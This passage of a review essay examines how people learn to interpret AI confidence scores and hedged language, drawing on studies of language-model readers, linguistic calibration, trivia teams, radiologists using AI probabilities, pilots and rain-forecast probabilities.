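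The same participants showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because they never learned which assessments were right. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. The paper takes this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality between the sets. But the AI's performance varied between sets, so the gap would have varied too, even if everyone had always given the same trust rating.

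### When the system changes

What people learn about a score applies only while the score keeps its meaning. For example, a user may have learned from experience that an AI's "99" means 90% and its "70" means 50%. If the developer then recalibrates the system to display 90% and 50% without telling the user, the adjustments the user has learned to make no longer apply.

Improving a model's calibration can make a user worse off for a time. If the user still applies the log-odds curve that fitted the old display, with an intercept of about −0.50 and a slope of about 0.59, he or she will read the new 90% as 69% and the new 50% as 38%. The ECE has dropped from 0.145 to 0, but the user's average error has risen from 0 to about 0.17. A user who is right 75% of the time alone will stop following the answers marked 90% and lose 15 percentage points of accuracy on them. The loss is temporary if feedback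 continues.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people also often keep trusting a system after an update has made it less accurate, and that even a simple notice of an update can help repair trust after failures. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, a message after question 15 that the developer had fixed a fault might have sped up recovery by giving participants a reason to treat the AI's five mistakes as out of date. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test this, but they name trust repair as a subject for future research.

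### Learning about one's own confidence

An AI's scores can also change how people judge themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. After looking at 40 examples, they judged 100 cells and were told the correct answer after each. They then judged 100 more and saw the AI's prediction after each instead of the correct answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, for a possible bonus of $4.

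The AI was right about 94% of the time, and participants read this before they used it. One group of 100 saw the AI's original probabilities, which were much too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than 80% of the cells. The third saw only the AI's classification, "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers measured self-calibration with the reliability term of the Brier score, where 0 is perfect. All three groups began at about 0.065. The group that saw the cautious probabilities improved to about 0.041, a fall that the statistical model put at 0.020 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.030). The other two groups hardly changed. The cautious probabilities were poorly calibrated to the AI's own accuracy, but they were the only display that improved people's later, unaided judgments.

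It did so by making people's estimates less extreme. At the start, ignoring a small general bias, cells that participants gave a 90% chance of being a blast were blasts only about 65% of the time. In the final test, the figure was about 77% for the group with the cautious display. This group didn't become better than the others at telling the cells apart. The share of cells classified correctly, about 70% at first, rose by three or four points in every group, and the differences in resolution between groups were too uncertain to count as evidence. An exploratory analysis also gave no sign that the group had learned which cells deserved more certainty than others.

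Participants seem to have picked up the AI's general level of caution, which resembles the drift that Li, Yang and colleagues found in *As Confidence Aligns*. This happened to help, because novices who are right 70% of the time but often state near-certainty need to become more cautious, and a hesitant AI moves them in that direction. The same display would presumably worsen the calibration of someone who was already too cautious. The experiment had no group that was only told "people are usually too sure of themselves on this task", so it doesn't show that the individual probabilities were necessary.

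The "human calibration" in the title means self-calibration, not calibrated trust. Nobody asked participants how likely the AI's predictions were to be correct, and they took the final test without AI. A participant could have become better self-calibrated and still had a poor idea of what the AI's probabilities meant. Anyone who took the cautious probabilities at face value would have underestimated the AI's accuracy.

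The experiment also shows that outcome feedback teaches people to read an AI's confidence better than it teaches them to judge their own. Li and Steyvers' participants needed only 50 outcomes to learn to read an AI's score, but the novices were still badly overconfident in their own judgments during 100 rounds of feedback. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which such feedback failed to improve self-calibration. In Ma and colleagues' study, it helped to show people how their earlier confidence compared with their accuracy, which meant they didn't have to tally their own results.

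A designer may therefore face a conflict between helping people decide now and helping them judge better later. The paper notes that Vodrahalli and colleagues improved assisted decisions by making the advice more extreme, while the novices learned more from less extreme advice. It proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any signal adjusted for teaching, rather than secretly misreporting the model's uncertainty.

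## Language models and their readers

Experiments on displayed confidence usually show people one score beside one answer. Language models produce answers in prose, and readers may judge an answer by its prose, whether or not a score appears beside it.

### Several confidences in one answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter is one measure of its confidence. The model can also write "I'm 80% sure", but it generates this percentage as text, and the figure can differ from the probability of the letter. Hedges such as "probably" express confidence less precisely. A long and fluent explanation can also make an answer seem likely to be right, even without a number or a hedge.

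These measures can give different results. Suppose an AI's letter probabilities are calibrated, at 90% for half of its answers and 50% for the other half, but it writes "I'm 95% sure" after every answer and explains them all equally well. The written percentages have an ECE of 0.25, and a reader sees no difference between the two halves.

Recalibrating a language model's probabilities may not change the text a reader sees. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This changes the probabilities but not their order, so a model that always writes its most likely token will produce the same text as before. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, add that established recalibration methods don't apply to long answers, which may contain many claims, each with its confidence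 expressed in words.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in free text. A model that is certain that Paris is the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of only 60% as its first word, because the answer could begin with "The" instead. And a long answer may be reliable in one paragraph and doubtful in the next. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that after readers notice the doubtful parts, they must still decide which ones matter for their task and what to do about them in the time they have.

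### How much the models' own confidence is worth

Recent evidence suggests that resolution is harder to improve than calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that earlier work obtained well-calibrated confidence from language models, but argues that this confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In the results it reviews, the AUC for factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85.

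Even with an AUC of 0.85, a model must withhold many right answers to remove most of its errors. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the answers it still gives are wrong. If its confidence follows the same kind of bell curves as in Li and Steyvers' dot task, it must withhold about 46% of its right answers at an AUC of 0.85, and about 96% at an AUC of 0.70. In a similar example in the paper, the same reduction in errors requires withholding more than half of the right answers.

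Displayed scores did worse in a trivia tournament with 16 AI agents, organised by Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026). The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each showed a confidence score with its answer. When the human players and the AI disagreed, using the score to decide who was right worked little better than chance. Users most need the score in these disagreements, though newer models may do better.

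*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) attributes language models' overconfidence to their training data, the context of the conversation and the training that makes them helpful. All three can affect the wording of an answer without making it more likely to be right.

### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

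Two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered exam-style multiple-choice questions. The researchers took the probabilities of the four answer letters, scaled them to add up to 100%, and used the highest as the model's confidence. A third model, GPT-4o mini, answered trivia questions in a few words. Because the same answer can be worded in different ways, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

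Each model then wrote an explanation of its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence. A later experiment varied the wording of the explanations. The "matched" columns show results for explanations whose wording fitted the model's confidence.

| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default text | ECE: readers, matched text | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default text | AUC: readers, matched text |
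|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. With default explanations, it was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM2, mainly because readers overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only slightly better than chance.

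GPT-4o mini had a calibration gap of only 0.024 but the largest discrimination gap of the three models, at 0.188. Readers can therefore have an ECE close to the model's and still lose much of the information in its confidence. Similar ECEs also don't mean that the model and its readers made the same mistakes, because ECE ignores whether confidence was too high or too low, and this model was underconfident on the trivia questions.

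The choice of questions probably exaggerated some of the readers' overconfidence. The researchers included more hard questions than usual to cover every level of model confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of an initial sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who applied the first figure to every answer would have overestimated the model's accuracy by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose accuracy was about 50% in both sets.

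### Wording, length and confidence

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that expressed the model's confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the expression of confidence. The researchers varied the wording independently of the model's actual confidence.

Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. Across all three models, readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (an evidence ratio of 25 to 1). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. But the extra words didn't help readers find mistakes. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

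Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used the existing ratings rather than running a new experiment, keeping only those in which the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" ones up to 75%, and "sure" ones above that. Matching reduced readers' ECE and raised their AUC for all three models.

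These estimates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings that produced the estimates. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' ECE was 0.203 and their AUC was 0.649, so the improvement was a little over half of that reported. Still, a different way of rewriting the explanations gave similar results with another 81 people.

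In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording made their trust better calibrated but didn't make their answers more accurate. They usually agreed with the model, and when they changed its answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little immediate use to a reader who has no better one, but it could help a reader who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

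Asking a model to hedge can also damage its reasoning. In one example from the study, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When the researchers asked for a short explanation of why it was unsure, it gave a confused argument about velocities before and after the collision, then chose a different answer. A developer who wants to change only the tone of an explanation needs to check that the content has stayed the same.

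### Turning phrases into numbers

A hedge can be calibrated only if it corresponds to some probability. Band and colleagues match hedges to probabilities using a list of typical interpretations from a 1990 study by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten.

| Phrase | Typical reading |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% |
| Likely, probable | 75% |
| Good chance | 65% |
| Toss-up | 50% |
| Possible | 30% |
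| Unlikely | 15% |
| Doubtful, improbable | 10% |
| Almost impossible | 5% |

A model could use such a list to choose its words, writing "likely" for answers that are right 75% of the time. But readers interpret these words differently. If one reader takes "likely" as 75% and another as 60%, the first reader's trust is calibrated, while the second underestimates the answer's chance of being right by 15 percentage points. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants agreed only partly about which explanation styles conveyed more confidence. The average correlation between two participants' ratings of the styles was about 0.55 in the multiple-choice experiments and 0.34 in the trivia experiment.

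*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after reading a particular phrase. The rate was 96% for "I am certain it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These rates don't show how likely readers thought the answers were to be correct. Small differences may be noise, since the rate was 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's".

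The low rate for "I'm not sure" matters because that phrase was by far the most common expression of doubt in the paper's collection of chat model responses. If a model uses it for answers that are right 60% of the time, many readers will discard answers that are better than their own guesses.

Measuring the calibration of ordinary prose requires many more phrases than Wallsten's list contains. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) built a larger collection by asking a model to write 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from a very confident reply to a refusal, and having people rate them. Even a large collection may not show what a phrase means in a given conversation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* explains that people's hedges depend on their knowledge, speaking habits and social position. A reader may know how a cautious colleague uses "probably", but that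 knowledge may not apply to a language model.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether it matters who seems to be uncertain. They asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any sources they liked. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" in half of the answers, another saw an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" in half, and the third saw no hedges.

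People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people following fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. This is suggestive evidence that first-person wording works better, but a significant effect and a nonsignificant one may still be similar in size.

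The researchers assigned hedges to answers at random, so the experiment didn't test calibrated hedges, and a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges could still help because the search engine was right no more than half the time, and anyone whose own research was right more often than that benefited from following it less. If a search engine were more accurate than its readers, random hedges would tend to lower their accuracy. The finding supports hedging as a way to make people more careful with a poor system, but it doesn't show how much hedges help when they depend on the chance of an error.

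*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations within an answer and for the whole answer. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for relations led people to click fewer links, search the web less and report relying more on the AI. A display meant to encourage checking can therefore reduce it, perhaps because readers assume that the system has already found the weak points.

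In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to trust text with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, so sources can mislead readers who don't open them.

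### Confidence in a trivia tournament

The people in these experiments mostly answered questions outside their expertise. Gor and colleagues' tournament had 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams, who competed for prizes and could become familiar with their AI teammates. For each part of a bonus question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided on a final answer.

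The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, an AI picked at random was right 59.4%, and the teams' final answers were right 81.7%. The question writers had looked for weaknesses in both people and AI systems, so combining the two may have helped more than it would on ordinary questions.

The confidence scores contributed little to this success. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, an explanation in 4.4%, and a confidence score in only 2.2%. When they relied on confidence, they were right about half the time. Players may have considered the scores without mentioning them, but Gor and colleagues also found that confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched to an AI's answer.

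The scores were hard to use partly because each team saw them from two agents with different builders. In one round, an agent with 93% confidence wrongly identified an element as carbon, while the other, with 87%, correctly chose nitrogen. Without knowing how often each agent was right at the confidence it reported, a player could not compare the scores, so it was reasonable to ignore them.

The quality of the explanations mattered more. When an explanation cited specific clues in the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, an agent with 95% confidence agreed with the team's answer, and another with 80% confidence disagreed. The players found the second agent's use of the question's text more convincing and switched to its answer, which was correct.

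But players often judged explanations by the wrong features. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. Players' choices were more closely related to quotations and to similarities in wording between the explanation and the question. Of the leading predictors, only the use of evidence from the question was related to both correctness and players' choices.

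Relying on agreement was also risky. When a team was wrong and one of its AIs gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. Gor and colleagues report that decisions based on agreement between the AIs were always right, but also that when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. The first finding therefore can't cover every decision that agreement influenced.

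Teams improved with practice, even without better confidence scores. When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The study was observational, so several causes may have contributed, including the players' growing familiarity with particular AIs.

### Calibrating what the reader believes

Band and colleagues propose judging a text by the forecasts that its readers make. Suppose a doctor reads a patient summary that a model has written and later has to name the illness. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the text and $f(x,z)$ the probabilities that the reader gives to the possible answers. In the version of the definition closest to ECE, the model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

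$$P\bigl(\text{the reader's top answer is right} \mid \max f(x,z) = \beta\bigr) = \beta$$

for every probability $\beta$. When the reader is 80% sure of an answer after reading the text, that answer should be right 80% of the time. This is almost the same as the definition of calibrated trust, except that it treats the reader's accuracy as a property of the model's writing.

A text can therefore be calibrated for one reader and miscalibrated for another. The displayed scores of 99% and 70%, for example, are linguistically calibrated for a user who has learned that they mean 90% and 50%, but not for someone who takes them at face value. A model could also meet the definition by overstating its confidence to cautious readers, which raises the same questions of honesty as distorted scores.

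Readers who were always 70% sure, and right 70% of the time, would satisfy the definition of calibration, but their forecasts would have no resolution. Band and colleagues' training method discourages such uniform forecasts by rewarding the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, the model's average reward is −0.61 if readers forecast 70% on every question. It rises to −0.51 if they forecast 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and are right at those rates. The model therefore gets a higher reward for helping readers tell the two halves apart.

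In training, Llama 2 7B, a small language model, first writes eight paragraphs for each prompt. A larger model, Claude, combines them into one paragraph and bases its confidence in each claim on how often the claim appears. If nine samples in ten name the same band, for example, the summary might give that answer 90% confidence. The small model learns to imitate these summaries. It then practises on trivia topics and receives a reward based on a simulated reader's forecasts.

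The resulting model produced much better calibrated forecasts than versions trained only to be accurate, and its answers were about as accurate or better. The improvement held for human readers on trivia questions. With simulated readers, it extended to science questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

The simulated reader is the method's weakness, because the model learns to write for a reader that may not interpret text as people do. The human test only partly addresses this. Band and colleagues screened 117 workers, chose the best 15 and told them to interpret the text literally and ignore what they already knew. They later removed five whose judgments no longer agreed well with Claude's. Checking agreement with Claude is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it could also exclude careful people who interpret confidence differently.

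Even after this selection, the correlation between people's confidence and Claude's was only 0.626 for the fully trained model. People agreed with each other considerably more than with the simulated reader, with a correlation of 0.886 on a small subset of the examples. Their overall calibration still resembled that of the simulated readers, which can happen when individual differences cancel out.

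The comparison with ordinary text also depends on readers taking that text literally. Band and colleagues treat a paragraph without confidence statements as 100% confident, so its ECE is its error rate. Their human readers, following instructions, interpreted such paragraphs in almost the same way. Steyvers and colleagues' readers had no such instruction and did not treat every answer as certain. Their ECE for answers from GPT-4o mini was 0.165, but it would have been 0.37 if they had been certain of every answer. Ordinary readers already discount confident prose somewhat, so linguistic calibration may benefit them less than the test suggests.

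Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's confidence statements are percentages, which are easier to interpret than hedges. They suggest studying how closely people and language models agree on ambiguous phrases, so that developers could train models for particular groups of users. This would require forecasts from people reading as they normally do, including those who misread a percentage or are impressed by a long answer.

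## Professionals and the public with probability forecasts

Most participants in these experiments worked on unfamiliar tasks and earned a few cents for a right answer. Radiologists and pilots know their tasks well, and their mistakes can kill people. People who follow weather forecasts have years of practice with displayed probabilities. These groups might use confidence scores better than people recruited online.

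### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

The most detailed evidence comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the latest version of a working paper first released in 2023. They asked 227 radiologists to examine chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

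Radiologists saw each patient's X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. In one group, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 assessed each of their 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated assessments show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

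Five experienced chest radiologists judged every case to establish the right answers. A condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the participants. AUC is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a patient without it.

Yet showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their estimates on average. With only the X-ray, their estimates were 0.226 away from the standard. The AI's probabilities increased this error by 0.003, less than the standard error of 0.004, while clinical history reduced it by 0.009. The radiologists did use the AI, as their estimates moved about 18% closer to its probabilities. They also took about 4% longer with it.

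The average combines opposite effects. Seeing the AI's predicted probability made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure, but less accurate if they had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

The radiologists therefore misused the score despite their expertise. Some of them could win $120 for accurate estimates, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Radiologists might perform differently when a patient's care depends on their answers, which it didn't here, but the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for Stanford's hospital.

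About 60% of participants had already used AI tools in radiology. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain from the AI. But *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Daniel Martin's reanalysis of the same data, found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy.

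### Whether the AI's numbers were calibrated

The experiment would be a direct test of calibrated scores only if the AI's probabilities matched how often patients had each condition. Agarwal and colleagues don't report a calibration curve, but the probabilities seem to have been too high. They averaged about 31%, while the expert panel found the two main conditions in 14.7% of cases. If both averages cover the same conditions, the ECE was at least 0.16, because the average gap between predicted and observed rates can't be smaller than the difference between the two overall averages.

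For a case to count as positive, the panel had to be more than 50% sure on average, and a standard this strict could make an AI look too confident. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a cut-off of 30%, which changed the verdict in about 6% of cases. A lower cut-off can only add positive cases, so this would raise the positive rate to about 21%, still well below 31%.

The radiologists had little chance to discover this. Before they began, they saw the AI's accuracy and AUC for each condition, along with 50 example X-rays and the AI's numbers for them. AUC doesn't measure whether probabilities are too high. They also had to answer a true-or-false question about whether 80% meant 80 cases in 100. Presumably the correct answer was "true", so the instructions encouraged them to interpret the numbers literally. They never learned the panel's verdicts during the experiment, so they couldn't correct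 their interpretation of the numbers the way Li and Steyvers' participants did.

A miscalibrated display could explain part of the harm. Suppose a radiologist thinks an opacity is 20% likely, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. If only 15% of such patients have an opacity, the radiologist's average error rises from 0.29 to 0.36. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists combined the evidence badly, or combined it well but misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. A recalibrated display might have shown which explanation was right, but the experiment didn't include one.

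### Errors in combining the evidence

To describe how the radiologists used the AI, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the cases that the same person had read both with and without it. Let $h$ be the radiologist's probability without the AI and $p$ the probability with it. Let $E$ be the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's number should change the odds. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

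A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has $b = d = 1$ and accounts for what they already know when calculating $E$. The best-fitting version had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, with $E$ calculated as though the AI and the radiologist had separate evidence.

The low value of $b$ means radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 30% likely, and the AI's number is new evidence that should triple the odds. The correct answer is 56%, but a radiologist with the fitted weights would say 39%.

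A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence counts the same X-ray twice, and may also adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a clear shadow and thinks this patient is 60% likely to have it, but the AI gives 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition because it is twice the usual rate, so treating it as separate evidence would push the radiologist above 60%. But if the AI normally gives much higher probabilities for X-rays with such a clear shadow, its 30% is a reason to go below 60%.

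Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a radiologist's only mistake is giving the AI too little weight, seeing its prediction never makes the decision worse, because the radiologist's estimate moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can make a decision worse, so they need this second error to explain why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm.

The evidence that radiologists gave the AI too little weight is weaker than the evidence about overlap. The estimate assumes that each radiologist's own probabilities were correct, but the radiologists gave an average probability of 23% to conditions that the panel found in about 15% of cases. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the unaided probabilities before fitting the formula, they got nearly equal weights of 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. Some of the apparent neglect of the AI may therefore have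 been poor self-calibration. The formula fitted much less well after recalibration, but the version that ignored overlap still fitted better than the alternatives.

### What a correct combination would have gained

The researchers used a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's, which gave them an estimate of the best possible use of both. They sorted the cases by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as separate from their own. The last row of the table is the average of the other three, weighted by their share of cases. Negative numbers mean estimates moved closer to the standard.

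| If the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of cases | Change in error, as observed | Change in error, correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All cases | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 |

A correct combination would have removed about a third of the radiologists' average error, but the radiologists achieved none of that reduction. Part of it has little to do with the AI, because the statistical model also corrects for radiologists who state probabilities that are too high, which a developer could do without showing them anything. The gain is still real but looks more modest when measured by AUC, which ignores whether probabilities are too high or too low overall. A simpler combination of the radiologists' and the AI's probabilities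 had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

Since the radiologists didn't combine the AI's number with their own evidence correctly, Agarwal and colleagues consider using the number to decide who should handle each case. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. However high that cost, radiologists should see no more than about half of the cases, most of them without the AI's number. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's number.

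This policy takes the quality of people's judgment as fixed. The participants got no feedback and no training in how to combine the numbers, and Agarwal and colleagues say that both deserve study. Their results are strong evidence against simply adding a probability to a radiologist's screen, but weaker evidence that radiologists can't learn to use one or would misuse a calibrated one.

### Pilots with a changing confidence display

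An earlier experiment with professionals had a better result. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and respond to ice on an aircraft. Operators of such aids usually know only how reliable the system is overall, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case.

Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator with a decision aid. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw a display of its current confidence and how that had changed over time. Pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

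Because the comparison is between a constant score and one that varies with the case, it tests the value of resolution but doesn't show whether the confidence had to be calibrated. A pilot who sees confidence falling has a reason to reconsider, even if the exact level is wrong.

The pilots' result may differ from the radiologists' because their tasks were different. The pilots soon found out whether their response was working, and they could use the confidence display to judge when to try something else. The radiologists had to combine two probabilities based on the same image and never saw the outcome. But this explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in the AI, sample size and comparison group.

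### What "a 30% chance of rain" means

The longest public experience with displayed probabilities comes from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and both forecasters and the public resisted them at first. Forecasters set these numbers by judgment, so their calibration was an open question. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments with forecasters at four weather offices. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) summarises routine and experimental forecasts and concludes that forecasters can state such probabilities with good calibration.

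Weather forecasters have ideal conditions for learning calibration because they make similar predictions every day and find out the next day whether it rained. The public gets the same feedback, so if calibrated numbers and long practice were enough for a shared understanding, rain forecasts should have produced one.

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase in its title means. The standard meaning is that when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day in three out of ten cases. A majority gave this answer only in New York. People in each of the European cities rated it the least appropriate choice. They preferred the reading that it will rain 30% of the time, followed by the reading that it will rain in 30% of the area.

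Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the group of cases that the percentage describes. Without it, "30%" could mean a share of days, hours or square miles. They recommend stating the class.

People may not need to define a probability to act sensibly on it. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40%, but not when it is 20%, may have learned from experience at which probabilities they tend to get wet. Some evidence supports this view. Nakajima and Ohta (1989) asked 274 Japanese students how necessary it was for an imaginary person to take an umbrella in 16 situations, and the students rated it as more necessary when the probability of rain was higher. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's psychology dissertation, cites a small body of research suggesting that non-experts can effectively use probabilities in weather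 forecasts.

The reply is right for only some decisions. The table shows what each reading implies for a person who stays in one place, assuming every part of the area is equally likely to get the rain.

| Reading of "30%" | Chance of rain at some point in the day | Chance of rain at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| On three in ten days like this | 30% | 30% or less |
| In 30% of the area | 30% | 30% or less |
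| For 30% of the time | 100% | 30% |

Someone planning a picnic in one park can misread a 30% chance of rain as rain over 30% of the area and still make the right choice. Someone who reads it as rain for 30% of the day expects about seven hours of rain, and may cancel a picnic that had a 70% chance of staying dry. The same misreading does less harm to someone planning a short walk. A person who manages roads across a region needs to distinguish a 30% chance of rain from certain rain in 30% of the area.

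A survey of definitions can therefore overstate the practical problem, because some people who choose the wrong definition would still act correctly. The umbrella experiment can understate it, because answers can rise with the forecast even if people start taking an umbrella at the wrong point. The correlations in Nizri and colleagues' rain task have the same limitation. Testing whether people's trust in rain forecasts is calibrated would require asking them how likely they think rain is and comparing their answers with the weather, which neither the survey nor the umbrella experiment did.

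The same ambiguity affects a medical AI. Agarwal and colleagues explain that an opacity on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. An AI that sees only the image must give two patients with identical X-rays the same probability of pneumonia, even if only one of them has a cough. A doctor who doesn't know that this probability covers patients both with and without a cough can't tell how much to adjust it.

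### What records of use can show

Unlike experiments, hospital records can show what happens over years of real work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The records cover more than 100,000 scans. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it cleared.

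They rejected fewer flags as they gained experience, from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. An experiment lasting a few hours could not have found such a slow change. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted almost all of them.

Rejection rates alone can't show whether the radiologists learned to trust a good system. If 88% of the flags were right, the radiologists began by rejecting too many and ended by rejecting about the right number. If only 70% were right, they began by rejecting the right number and ended by accepting at least 18 false alarms in every 100 flags. Even if their rejection rate matched the error rate, they could have been rejecting the wrong flags.

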